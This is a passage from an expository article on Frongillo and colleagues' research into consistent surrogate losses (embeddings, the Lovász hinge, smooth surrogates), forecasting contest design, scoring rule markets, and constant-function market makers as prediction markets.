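which falls from 1.4 at u = −1 to 0.6 at u = 1. Beyond 1 it rises again. The best output is therefore 1, or "spam", and the loss there is twice the 30% chance of error. A straight line also pushed Marguerite's stationmasters to 0% and 100%. That ruined her probability forecasts, but it suits a spam filter, which has only two possible answers.

### Embeddings

Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner turned this example into a general method in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2019). A surrogate embeds a loss if one can assign each answer its own point among the surrogate's possible outputs so that the surrogate equals the original loss at those points, and an answer is optimal for the original loss exactly when its point is optimal for the surrogate. The hinge loss embeds twice the classification error, with the answers at 1 and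 −1.

Their theorems are about polyhedral losses, which are convex and made of flat pieces, as the hinge loss is made of two straight lines. They proved that:

- for every loss with finitely many answers and outcomes, some polyhedral loss embeds it;
- every polyhedral loss embeds some loss of this kind;
- every polyhedral loss has a link that makes it consistent for the loss it embeds.

The second result is useful for diagnosis because any polyhedral surrogate solves some problem, even if it isn't the one its inventors intended, and the framework shows how to identify that problem.

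The proof of the first result builds a surrogate that works like a prediction market. The output u is now a list of numbers, one for each possible outcome, and one can think of it as a bundle of contracts that pays u_y if outcome y happens. The loss is the price of the bundle minus what it pays:

L(u, y) = C(u) − u_y.

A trader with belief p would buy the bundle whose expected payoff most exceeds its price. Let B(p) be the Bayes risk of the original loss at p. Finocchiaro and colleagues set the price C(u) of bundle u to the highest value, over all beliefs p, of the bundle's expected payoff plus B(p). The trader's best expected profit is then −B(p), so the surrogate and the original loss have the same Bayes risk, a condition they show is equivalent to embedding. For two outcomes, this construction gives half the hinge loss whenever u₁ − u₂ is between −1 and 1.

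Finding the link takes more care, because training gets close to the minimum without reaching it. Suppose the spam filter answered "spam" only when u is at least 1. The exact minimum would still give the right answer, but a model that output 0.999 would call the message legitimate. A cut-off at 0 leaves a margin of 1 on either side. In general, a polyhedral loss has finitely many sets of optimal outputs, even though infinitely many beliefs are possible. One can therefore put a buffer of the same small width around every set and require each output in the buffer to link to an answer that is optimal for that set. If the buffers are narrow enough, these requirements never conflict.

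The longer version, *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022), adds a simple test for consistency. If a polyhedral surrogate gives the right answers at its exact minima, some link makes it consistent. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024.

The framework soon settled a question about top-k classification, in which a program names k labels and is right if the true one is among them. Yang and Koyejo had shown that several hinge-like surrogates for this task were inconsistent, and suggested that perhaps no surrogate could be convex, hinge-like and consistent. The first theorem implies that one must exist. Finocchiaro, Frongillo, Emma Goodwill and Thilagar constructed one in 2022 and also worked out which problems the older surrogates solve. One of them solves a variant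 in which the program may name fewer than k labels, and the penalty for a miss is smaller the fewer it names. This variant could suit a search engine that can fill the unused space with advertisements.

### How few outputs are enough

The market-like construction needs one output for each possible outcome. This is infeasible for tasks such as labelling every pixel of a photo, where each additional pixel doubles the number of outcomes.

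Suppose a program must identify a dog as one of 1,000 breeds but may abstain for half the penalty for an error. A surrogate loss designed by Harish Ramaswamy and colleagues gives each breed its own code of ten digits, each 1 or −1, and takes the largest of the ten digits' hinge losses. The program abstains if all ten outputs are zero. This surrogate, which inspired the embedding framework, needs 10 outputs, while the best smooth loss known in 2019 needed 999.

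*Embedding Dimension of Polyhedral Losses* (2020), by Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, showed that a single output is enough only if the possible answers are orderable. Roughly, this means that they can be lined up so that, as beliefs shift gradually, the best answer changes only from one neighbour to the next. Ratings of low, medium and high meet this condition if a two-step mistake is penalised twice as heavily as a one-step mistake. Cat, dog and bird do not if all mistakes are penalised equally, because the most likely animal can change directly from any one to any other, but the two at the ends of a line are not neighbours. In 2021 the same researchers derived more general lower bounds on the number of outputs needed, a question closely related to elicitation complexity.

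### Whether a good surrogate score means good answers

Consistency only describes what happens with unlimited data. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, studied how well progress on the surrogate carries over to the original problem. They used regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. For every consistent polyhedral surrogate, regret under the original loss is at most a constant times regret under the surrogate. The constant is smaller when the link leaves wider buffers. For surrogates that are smooth and strongly curved, the best possible bound on the original regret is proportional to the square root of the surrogate regret.

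For example, suppose an email has a 51% chance of being spam, and the spam filter's model outputs a number just below zero, so it wrongly answers "legitimate". That answer will be wrong 51% of the time instead of 49%, a regret of 0.02. The model's expected hinge loss is about 1 and the lowest possible is 0.98, so the hinge regret is also 0.02. Under the smooth loss (1 − uy)², the expected loss is again about 1, but the lowest possible is 0.9996. The regret is only 0.0004, the square of 0.02, so the model's loss is nearly the lowest possible even though its answer is wrong.

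This would favour polyhedral losses if both kinds trained equally fast, but smooth losses usually train faster. With n data points, regret typically shrinks like 1/n under a smooth surrogate and like 1/√n under a polyhedral one. The square root turns the smooth rate into 1/√n as well, so with a million data points both guarantees are on the order of one in a thousand. Frongillo and Waggoner suggest that polyhedral surrogates are therefore optimal in many cases. But the comparison ignores constants and any helpful structure in the data, so it doesn't show which loss will do better on a particular task.

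### The Lovász hinge

In some tasks, a program makes many yes-or-no decisions that are scored together. In image segmentation, for example, it marks each pixel as object or background. A common measure of error is the Jaccard loss, which is calculated by dividing the overlap between the true and predicted objects by their combined area, then subtracting the result from 1. If the object covers four pixels and the program marks three of them plus one background pixel, the overlap is 3, the combined area is 5, and the loss is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

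For a given image, this penalty is submodular, meaning that a mistake never adds more to the penalty when there are already other mistakes. Yu and Blaschko proposed a convex surrogate for such penalties, the Lovász hinge, which has one output per decision. It became widely used for segmentation, although nobody had shown that it was consistent.

Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2022), in *The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge*, studied penalties that depend only on which decisions are wrong. The Lovász hinge is generally not consistent for these penalties. It is consistent only if each mistake adds a fixed amount to the penalty, regardless of the other mistakes.

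The problem appears with just two pixels, when the penalty is 1 if either pixel is wrong. The Lovász hinge is then the larger of the two hinge losses, the same formula as for the dog breeds. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both pixels belong to the object and a 20% chance of each of the other three combinations. The best answer is to mark both as object. But outputs of 1 and 1 have an expected surrogate loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while outputs of 0 and 0 always have a loss of 1, so training drives both outputs to zero. The outputs would also be zero if both pixels had a 40% chance of being background and the other three combinations 20% each, so no link can recover the best answer in both cases.

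The Lovász hinge does solve what Finocchiaro and colleagues call the structured abstain problem, in which the program may skip any of the decisions. If W is the set of wrong answers, A is the set of skipped decisions, and f is the penalty, the loss is

f(W) + f(W and A together).

A wrong answer counts in both terms, and a skipped decision only in the second. Skipping both pixels in the example gives a loss of 0 + 1. Under these penalties, skipping exactly one decision is never better than the better of the two possible guesses, because its loss is the average of theirs.

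The obvious link, which skips every decision whose output is close to zero, is not always consistent. Suppose three outputs have sizes 0.9, 0.52 and 0.48. A cut-off at 0.5 separates the last two, although a tiny training error could have swapped them. The researchers instead place the cut-off in a wide gap between consecutive sizes. Their link answers the decisions above the gap and skips those below, so here it would answer the first and skip the other two. The same link works for every penalty of the type they consider.

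In *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025), Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve extended the work to penalties that depend on the true labels, including the Jaccard loss. They proved that with three or more decisions, the Lovász hinge is inconsistent for the Jaccard loss under the usual link, which takes the sign of each output. Unlike the earlier result, this one doesn't rule out every link.

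They also trained a standard segmentation network on the Pascal VOC 2012 photos and varied how readily the link abstains:

| Setting | Pixels skipped | Accuracy on the rest | Overlap divided by combined area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest abstentions | almost none | 87.9% | 0.641 |
| Middle | 0.9% | 88.3% | 0.648 |
| Most abstentions | 5.6% | 89.9% | 0.683 |

The gain in accuracy is modest, but the program skips pixels it is more likely to get wrong. The figures imply that it would have got about 45% of the 5.6% of pixels it skipped wrong, compared with 12% of all pixels. These results come from one network on one dataset, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

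Many segmentation tasks have more than two classes. For some of these, Finocchiaro and colleagues give each class a binary code, as with the dog breeds, and prove that the program can skip a whole pixel instead of individual digits of its code. The proof doesn't cover the usual multiclass version of the Jaccard loss, and it is still an open question whether the Lovász hinge is consistent for a sensible variant of that loss.

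### Smooth surrogates

To show that a polyhedral surrogate is consistent, it is enough to check its exact minima. In a second paper from May 2025, *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues examined whether the same check is enough for other convex losses.

It can fail if the loss has a single sharp corner. Suppose the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, so the spam filter should abstain when the chance of spam is between 25% and 75%. The surrogate (1 − uy)² + |u| has its minimum at exactly 0 throughout that range. At 76% the minimum is at 0.02, where the filter should answer "spam". As the chance falls towards 75%, the minimum approaches 0, so every small positive output has to mean "spam". But if the true chance is 50%, training will in practice produce something like 0.001 instead of exactly 0, and the filter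 will answer when it should abstain.

Rounding off the corner fixes this for losses with one output. Khurana and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, right answers at the exact minima are enough for smooth convex losses with one output, but not for those with two. Their counterexample has three outcomes and two possible answers, A and B. The loss has its minimum at (0, 0) for every belief along a line. B is the only best answer along this line except at one end, where A and B tie, so (0, 0) must be linked to B. Just past that end, A is the best answer, yet the minima there come arbitrarily close to (0, 0).

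Their remedy is a stricter test, strong indirect elicitation, which requires all beliefs that share a minimum to have exactly the same set of best answers. Any smooth convex surrogate that passes is consistent, under the same mild condition. If the surrogate is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, passing is also necessary for consistency. The test is no use for polyhedral losses, which always fail it. The hinge loss, for example, has a minimum at 1 both when the chance of spam is 70% and when it is 50%, but the two answers are equally good only at 50%.

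Because the test involves only exact minima, it shortens other researchers' page-long consistency proof to a few lines. The result for one output also gives a recipe for a smooth surrogate for any orderable problem. For low, medium and high ratings, Khurana and colleagues place the ratings two units apart on a number line, with medium at zero. The loss is half the squared distance from the output to the true rating, except that for low and high it becomes a straight line once the distance exceeds 1. Outputs between −1 and 1 mean "medium". The general theorems do not yet cover losses that stay at their minimum over an unlimited range of outputs, such as the widely used squared hinge loss.

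## Forecasting contests and market design with Bo Waggoner and students, 2015 to 2026

Frongillo and Bo Waggoner began working together while Waggoner was a doctoral student at Harvard, and Waggoner's thesis included some of their joint work. They wrote *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (2015) with Jake Abernethy. Waggoner was at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and later joined Frongillo on the Boulder faculty.

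In the 2015 design, a market maker posts a predictive model instead of a price. Anyone with relevant data can change the model, and the market maker later pays them according to how much the change reduced the model's error on test data. A published change could reveal sensitive data behind it, such as medical records. The market maker therefore adds random noise, enough to hide any one person's contribution but not the combined effect of many.

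Traders can profit by correcting the noise, so the subsidy could grow without limit. Frongillo and Waggoner capped the subsidy in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) by charging a small fee on each trade and expanding the market gradually as people joined.

### Why a single prize can reward dishonesty

A market of this kind pays everyone according to their score. Many forecasting contests, including those on the data-science competition platform Kaggle, instead give one prize to whoever has the highest total score.

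Suppose Ann and Ben forecast tomorrow's rain, and whoever has the smaller squared error wins a prize. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 60% and expects Ben to say 80%. If she says 60%, she wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she says 81%, she wins if it rains, which she thinks has a 60% chance. Under Marguerite's penalty, this exaggeration would raise her expected loss from $12 to about $14.20, but the prize depends only on whose error is smaller.

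In a contest with three forecasters, the best one may have no chance of winning. If the true probability of an event is 50% and two rivals say 10% and 90%, an honest forecast of 50% loses whether or not the event happens. In a real contest, Kaggle's 2017 March Mania, the winner admitted to skewing the predictions they submitted.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ELF, which awards one point per event by lottery and gives the prize to whoever collects the most points. Each forecast's score is 1 minus its squared error. With n forecasters, each has a 1/n chance of the point, raised or lowered by 1/n times the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores. Ann's chance of the point is 52% if she honestly says 60%, and just under 50% if she says 81%.

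ELF is exactly truthful but needs many events to identify the best forecaster. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning a point can exceed 2/n, so among 100 contestants even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the points on average. Unless there are many events, a bad forecaster will probably win more by luck.

### A lottery weighted by total score

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, gave up exact truthfulness to get a faster method. They borrowed Multiplicative Weights, a standard algorithm for choosing among experts. It works as follows:

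1. Each contestant submits a probability for every event.
2. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser adds up each contestant's scores.
3. The organiser multiplies each total by a small number η and raises e to that power, which gives the contestant's weight.
4. The organiser draws one winner at random, with chances proportional to the weights.

If η is 0.0025, a one-point lead multiplies a contestant's odds of winning against a rival by 1.0025, while a 1,000-point lead makes them about 12 to 1. A single forecast can change a total by at most one point, so it changes the chance of winning only slightly, and almost in proportion to the score. Maximising the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximising a proper score, which contestants do best by forecasting honestly.

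Frongillo and colleagues proved that any report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do. When η is 0.0025, a contestant has no reason to report a forecast more than one percentage point from their belief. This is a stronger guarantee than the usual approximate truthfulness, which limits only how much a forecaster can gain by lying and so allows large lies.

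They also showed that ELF needs far fewer events than its inventors had proved sufficient. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the number of events that guarantees a 95% chance of choosing a winner whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

| Method | 100 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| ELF, original analysis | 17.6 million | 2.25 billion |
| ELF, 2021 analysis | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
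| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

The number of events Multiplicative Weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even when given everyone's true beliefs.

The constants are still large. Kaggle's 2017 contest, with 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, had far too few events for the guarantee to apply. The target is also loose. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared gap between a contestant's beliefs and the true probabilities, so a contestant who is off by 30 percentage points on every event is within 0.1 of a perfect forecaster. But these are worst-case bounds, so an actual contest may need fewer events.

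The result assumes that events are independent, that contestants believe they are, that contestants don't change their beliefs because of what others report, and that they care only about winning. A smaller η reduces what contestants can gain by reporting strategically but requires more events. The random draw may be harder for practitioners to accept. *WOMAC* (2025), a later paper on contest design, lists among its criteria that the same predictions should always produce the same winner, and calls this important to practitioners.

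The same analysis applies to an algorithm that repeatedly chooses which expert to follow. Experts might misreport now in order to be chosen much later, and earlier guarantees covered only experts who cared about the next round. Frongillo and colleagues showed that after T rounds with n experts, the algorithm's total score falls short of what the best expert's true beliefs would have earned by at most

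2√(10 T log n).

With ten experts, that is at most about 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

### What happens in traditional contests

Organisers have mostly kept the highest-score rule, partly because of a common belief that honesty becomes the best strategy when there are many events. Mary Monroe, Anish Thilagar, Melody Hsu and Frongillo showed in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) that this is not always true. The paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2025.

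Suppose a contest covers nine events, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error wins. One contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance of happening. The only rival knows nothing and says 50% every time. If the better-informed contestant honestly says 90%, they win when at least seven of the events happen, which has a 94.7% chance. If they say 70%, six are enough, and their chance of winning rises to 99.2%. Their expected squared error per event also rises, from 0.09 to 0.13, but they expect to beat the rival by enough that they can give up some accuracy to make a loss less likely.

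Monroe and colleagues proved a general version in which one contestant knows the odds and everyone else starts from 50%. If there are at least 32 events, each with a probability of 10% or 90%, and the others are roughly honest, the informed contestant does better by moving every forecast 20 points towards 50% than by staying within about 4 points of the true probabilities. The hedged forecasts win whenever the honest ones would, and in some other cases. So no equilibrium is close to honest, however many events there are.

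The gain from hedging can be tiny, though. With 99 events in the example above, the honest leader would lose less than once in a million contests, so even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh it. The result matters most to an organiser who wants to use the forecasts, since the best contestant may be the one whose forecasts differ most from their beliefs. That contestant may still win, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best contestant usually does when there are enough events.

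They also found conditions under which two contestants stay nearly honest:

- Each thinks the contest is close, with a chance of winning of roughly 20% to 80%.
- Each is uncertain enough about the difference between their total scores.
- The possible score differences are spread smoothly, so that ties have no probability.

Near the middle of a bell curve, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line as the score improves, so contestants do best by maximising their expected score. The largest distortion in any forecast shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events. But if one contestant is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest makes the outcome nearly certain, and the contestants are no longer near the middle of the curve.

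With more than two contestants, each must beat the best score among the others, which encourages even skilled forecasters to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues think this is usual in practice. They suggest showing less information on public leaderboards, so that contestants don't know when they are far ahead or behind. Another possibility is to drop the low scorers and choose among the rest with a weighted lottery.

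In very large contests, everyone may give an extreme forecast. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, studied contestants who all hold the same beliefs and know it. Suppose 1,000 people forecast a single event that they all think has a 70% chance. In equilibrium, about 700 say 100% and 300 say 0%. The 700 share a 70% chance of winning and the 300 share a 30% chance, so everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Someone who honestly said 70% would never win, because other contestants would be closer whether or not the event happened.

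These are the same useless-looking forecasts that Marguerite received, but here the crowd's forecasts taken together reveal the probability. The winner is just lucky, and their forecast alone contains almost no information. If all contestants choose at random between the extremes using the same odds, those odds come within 1/n of the true probabilities in a large enough contest of n people. The theorem needs many more contestants than possible combinations of outcomes, so it suits contests with few events. Its guarantees begin at more than 2,000 contestants for ten events and more than two million for 20. What happens in contests of intermediate size is unknown.

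The same mathematics describes shops choosing locations. If customers always visit the nearest shop and enough shops compete, the shops will spread out in proportion to the customers.

### When events are correlated

The guarantees for ELF and Multiplicative Weights assumed independent events, but election results in neighbouring districts are often correlated. In the extreme case, a thousand events that always have the same outcome carry no more information than one.

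*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a subtler example. A coin toss decides whether every event has a 25% chance of happening or every event has a 75% chance. Before the toss, the best forecast for each event is 50%. But afterwards, either a forecaster who said 25% for every event or one who said 75% will look better, and adding more events makes the problem worse.

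They therefore limit the correlation with two numbers, b and c. Each event may be linked to any degree with the others in a block of at most b events, including itself. Knowing every outcome outside the block must change the event's probability by less than c. In a US congressional election, a block could be all the races in one state, while c would limit the effect of the national mood.

Under this condition, Multiplicative Weights still works if η is smaller. To find a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

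400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

events, provided that c is at most ε/20. For 100 contestants and the same target as before, this is about 390,000 events when b is 1 and 39 million when b is 10. Contestants still keep their reports within one percentage point of their beliefs.

Under the second limit, c is only half a percentage point at this target, so the national mood could barely affect any race. The factor b² may be an artefact of the proof. If events came in separate blocks of b identical copies, b times as many events should be enough. The researchers don't know whether their bound can be tightened to match.

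The theorem also assumes that every contestant's beliefs about the correlation between events fall within the same limits, so it doesn't cover a contestant who thinks all the events will go the same way. Another drawback is that accuracy is measured separately for each event, so adding a perfect copy of an event makes that event count twice. This paper also appeared at AAAI in 2025. Frongillo wrote it with Manuel Lladser, Thilagar and Waggoner, and Thilagar has worked on all four of these contest papers.

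### Which forecasts can be traded

A prediction market avoids the single-prize problem by paying traders for each improvement in the forecast. Hanson's version elicits probabilities, but the same payment rule works for any elicitable property, so traders could, for example, move a posted median instead of a probability.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, asked whether such a mechanism is really a market. They first showed that it is the only design in which honesty is optimal and nobody gains by splitting one trade into several. These conditions also rule out arbitrage, a guaranteed profit whatever happens. They then tested it against three further axioms:

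- **Bounded loss.** There is a limit to how much the market maker can lose.
- **Trade neutralisation.** A trader can always exchange a contract for a fixed sum that is more than its worst possible payoff.
- **Bounded trader budget.** Someone who disagrees with the posted figure can make a trade with a positive expected profit, however little they can afford to lose.

| Property | Bounded loss | Trade neutralisation | Bounded trader budget |
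|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Yes | No | No |
| Median | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean, finitely many outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean, outcomes without limit | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" means some market for the property satisfies the axiom. The last entry for the median assumes that traders never put positive probability on any single value.

A market for the mode, or most likely outcome, shows what goes wrong without neutralisation. Suppose traders guess which of three teams will win, and a correct guess scores $1. A trader who changes the posted guess from Reds to Blues gains $1 if Blues win and loses $1 if Reds win. If someone else then changes the guess to Greens, the first trader can no longer cancel the risk. Changing the guess back to Reds would cancel the loss if Reds win but create an equal loss if Greens win.

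A median market can trap traders in the same way. Suppose the score is the negative of the absolute error, and a trader raises the posted median rainfall from 1 inch to 2. The trader loses $1 if less than an inch falls. If others later lower the median to half an inch, the trader can't reduce that worst-case loss with another trade. Lowering the median further would increase the loss if between half an inch and an inch falls, and raising it would increase the loss if less than half an inch falls.

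The mean works better because its contracts behave like shares. Under squared error, a trader who raises the posted mean from 1 to 2 receives 2y − 3, where y is the outcome, as if they had paid $3 for two shares that are each worth y. If the posted mean later reaches 3, the trader can lower it to 2 and receive 5 − 2y, as if selling the two shares for $5. The trader then makes $2 whatever the outcome.

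Frongillo and Waggoner proved that when there are finitely many outcomes, neutralisation requires this share-like structure, although the market maker may restrict the quantities people can buy, for example to whole shares. This result is more restrictive than one might expect, since the axiom requires only a price slightly better than the worst case. They also designed a market for the ratio of two expected values, in which people trade one security for units of another instead of for cash.

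### Cryptocurrency exchanges as prediction markets

Many cryptocurrency exchanges also let users trade one asset directly for another. A constant-function market maker holds reserves of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves a chosen function of the reserves unchanged. The popular exchange Uniswap keeps the product of the two reserves constant for a pair of assets.

In *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023), Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner proved that exchanges known as constant-function market makers (CFMMs) are mathematically equivalent to prediction markets with share prices. Others had noticed similarities and used Uniswap's formula in prediction markets, but had no general method for converting one kind of market into the other.

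Suppose an exchange holds 100 "rain" tokens, each worth $1 if it rains, and 100 "dry" tokens, each worth $1 if it doesn't. Trades must keep the product of the two reserves at 10,000. A trader who takes 20 rain tokens leaves 80 in reserve, so the dry reserve must rise to 125, and the trader pays 25 dry tokens.

This can be turned into a prediction market because a rain token and a dry token together are always worth exactly $1. A trader can therefore turn $25 into 25 of each. The trader then gives the exchange the 25 dry tokens for 20 more rain tokens, and so has 45 rain tokens for $25.

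The matching prediction market charges the same amount. If it has sold q₁ rain contracts and q₂ dry contracts, its cost function is

C(q₁, q₂) = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)),

where k is 100 here. The cost rises from 100 to 125 when the trader buys 45 rain contracts, so the trader pays $25. The price of a rain contract rises from 50 cents to 61 cents, which is also the dry reserve, 125, divided by the total reserves, 205. A trader who thinks rain has a 61% chance would stop buying at this point.

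Conversely, a prediction market's cost function defines an exchange for any set of assets, whether or not they depend on an event. A simple conversion can let the exchange run out of an asset, so Frongillo and colleagues give a second one that adjusts prices to the size of the reserves. Applying it to Hanson's logarithmic market produces a new kind of exchange.

The paper also explains why the two designs coincide. A good exchange should never offer a trade that is plainly worse than another on offer, reward people for splitting up trades, or refuse to quote a rate between two assets. Its rates should also move against a trader who keeps buying the same asset. Any exchange that meets these conditions must be a constant-function market maker of a particular shape. That shape makes the matching prediction market reward traders for reporting their beliefs honestly, so each such exchange contains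 a proper scoring rule. The basic result assumes that the exchange charges no fees and accepts no new deposits, though real exchanges do both.

### When agreement means shared knowledge

Traders in a prediction market can settle on a price without having pooled what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and are asked whether the coins match. Each puts the chance at 50%, and hearing the other's estimate gives neither a reason to change their own. If they showed each other their coins, they would know the answer.

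*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), which Frongillo and Waggoner wrote with Eric Neyman, identifies a condition that rules this out. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if having one does not make the other more valuable. The coins are not substitutes, because either one is worthless alone but decisive once the other is known.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each roll a die and estimate the total. Alice rolls a 5 and says 8.5, while Bob rolls a 2 and says 5.5. Each can work out the other's roll from the other's estimate, so both move to 7, the true total. Under squared error, learning the second die is worth exactly as much as learning the first, so the dice only just count as substitutes.

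By the theorem, when evidence is substitutable in this sense, experts who nearly agree are close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their evidence. Once both know they hold the same estimate, neither expert's remaining evidence would change it on its own. Substitutable pieces of evidence are worth no more together than the sum of their separate values, so combining them would not change the estimate either.

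The result assumes that the experts start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and report honestly. It also assumes that their evidence remains substitutable given what they have already told each other. An estimate counts as accurate here if it is close to the best estimate from their combined evidence, which can still be far from the actual outcome if that evidence is poor.
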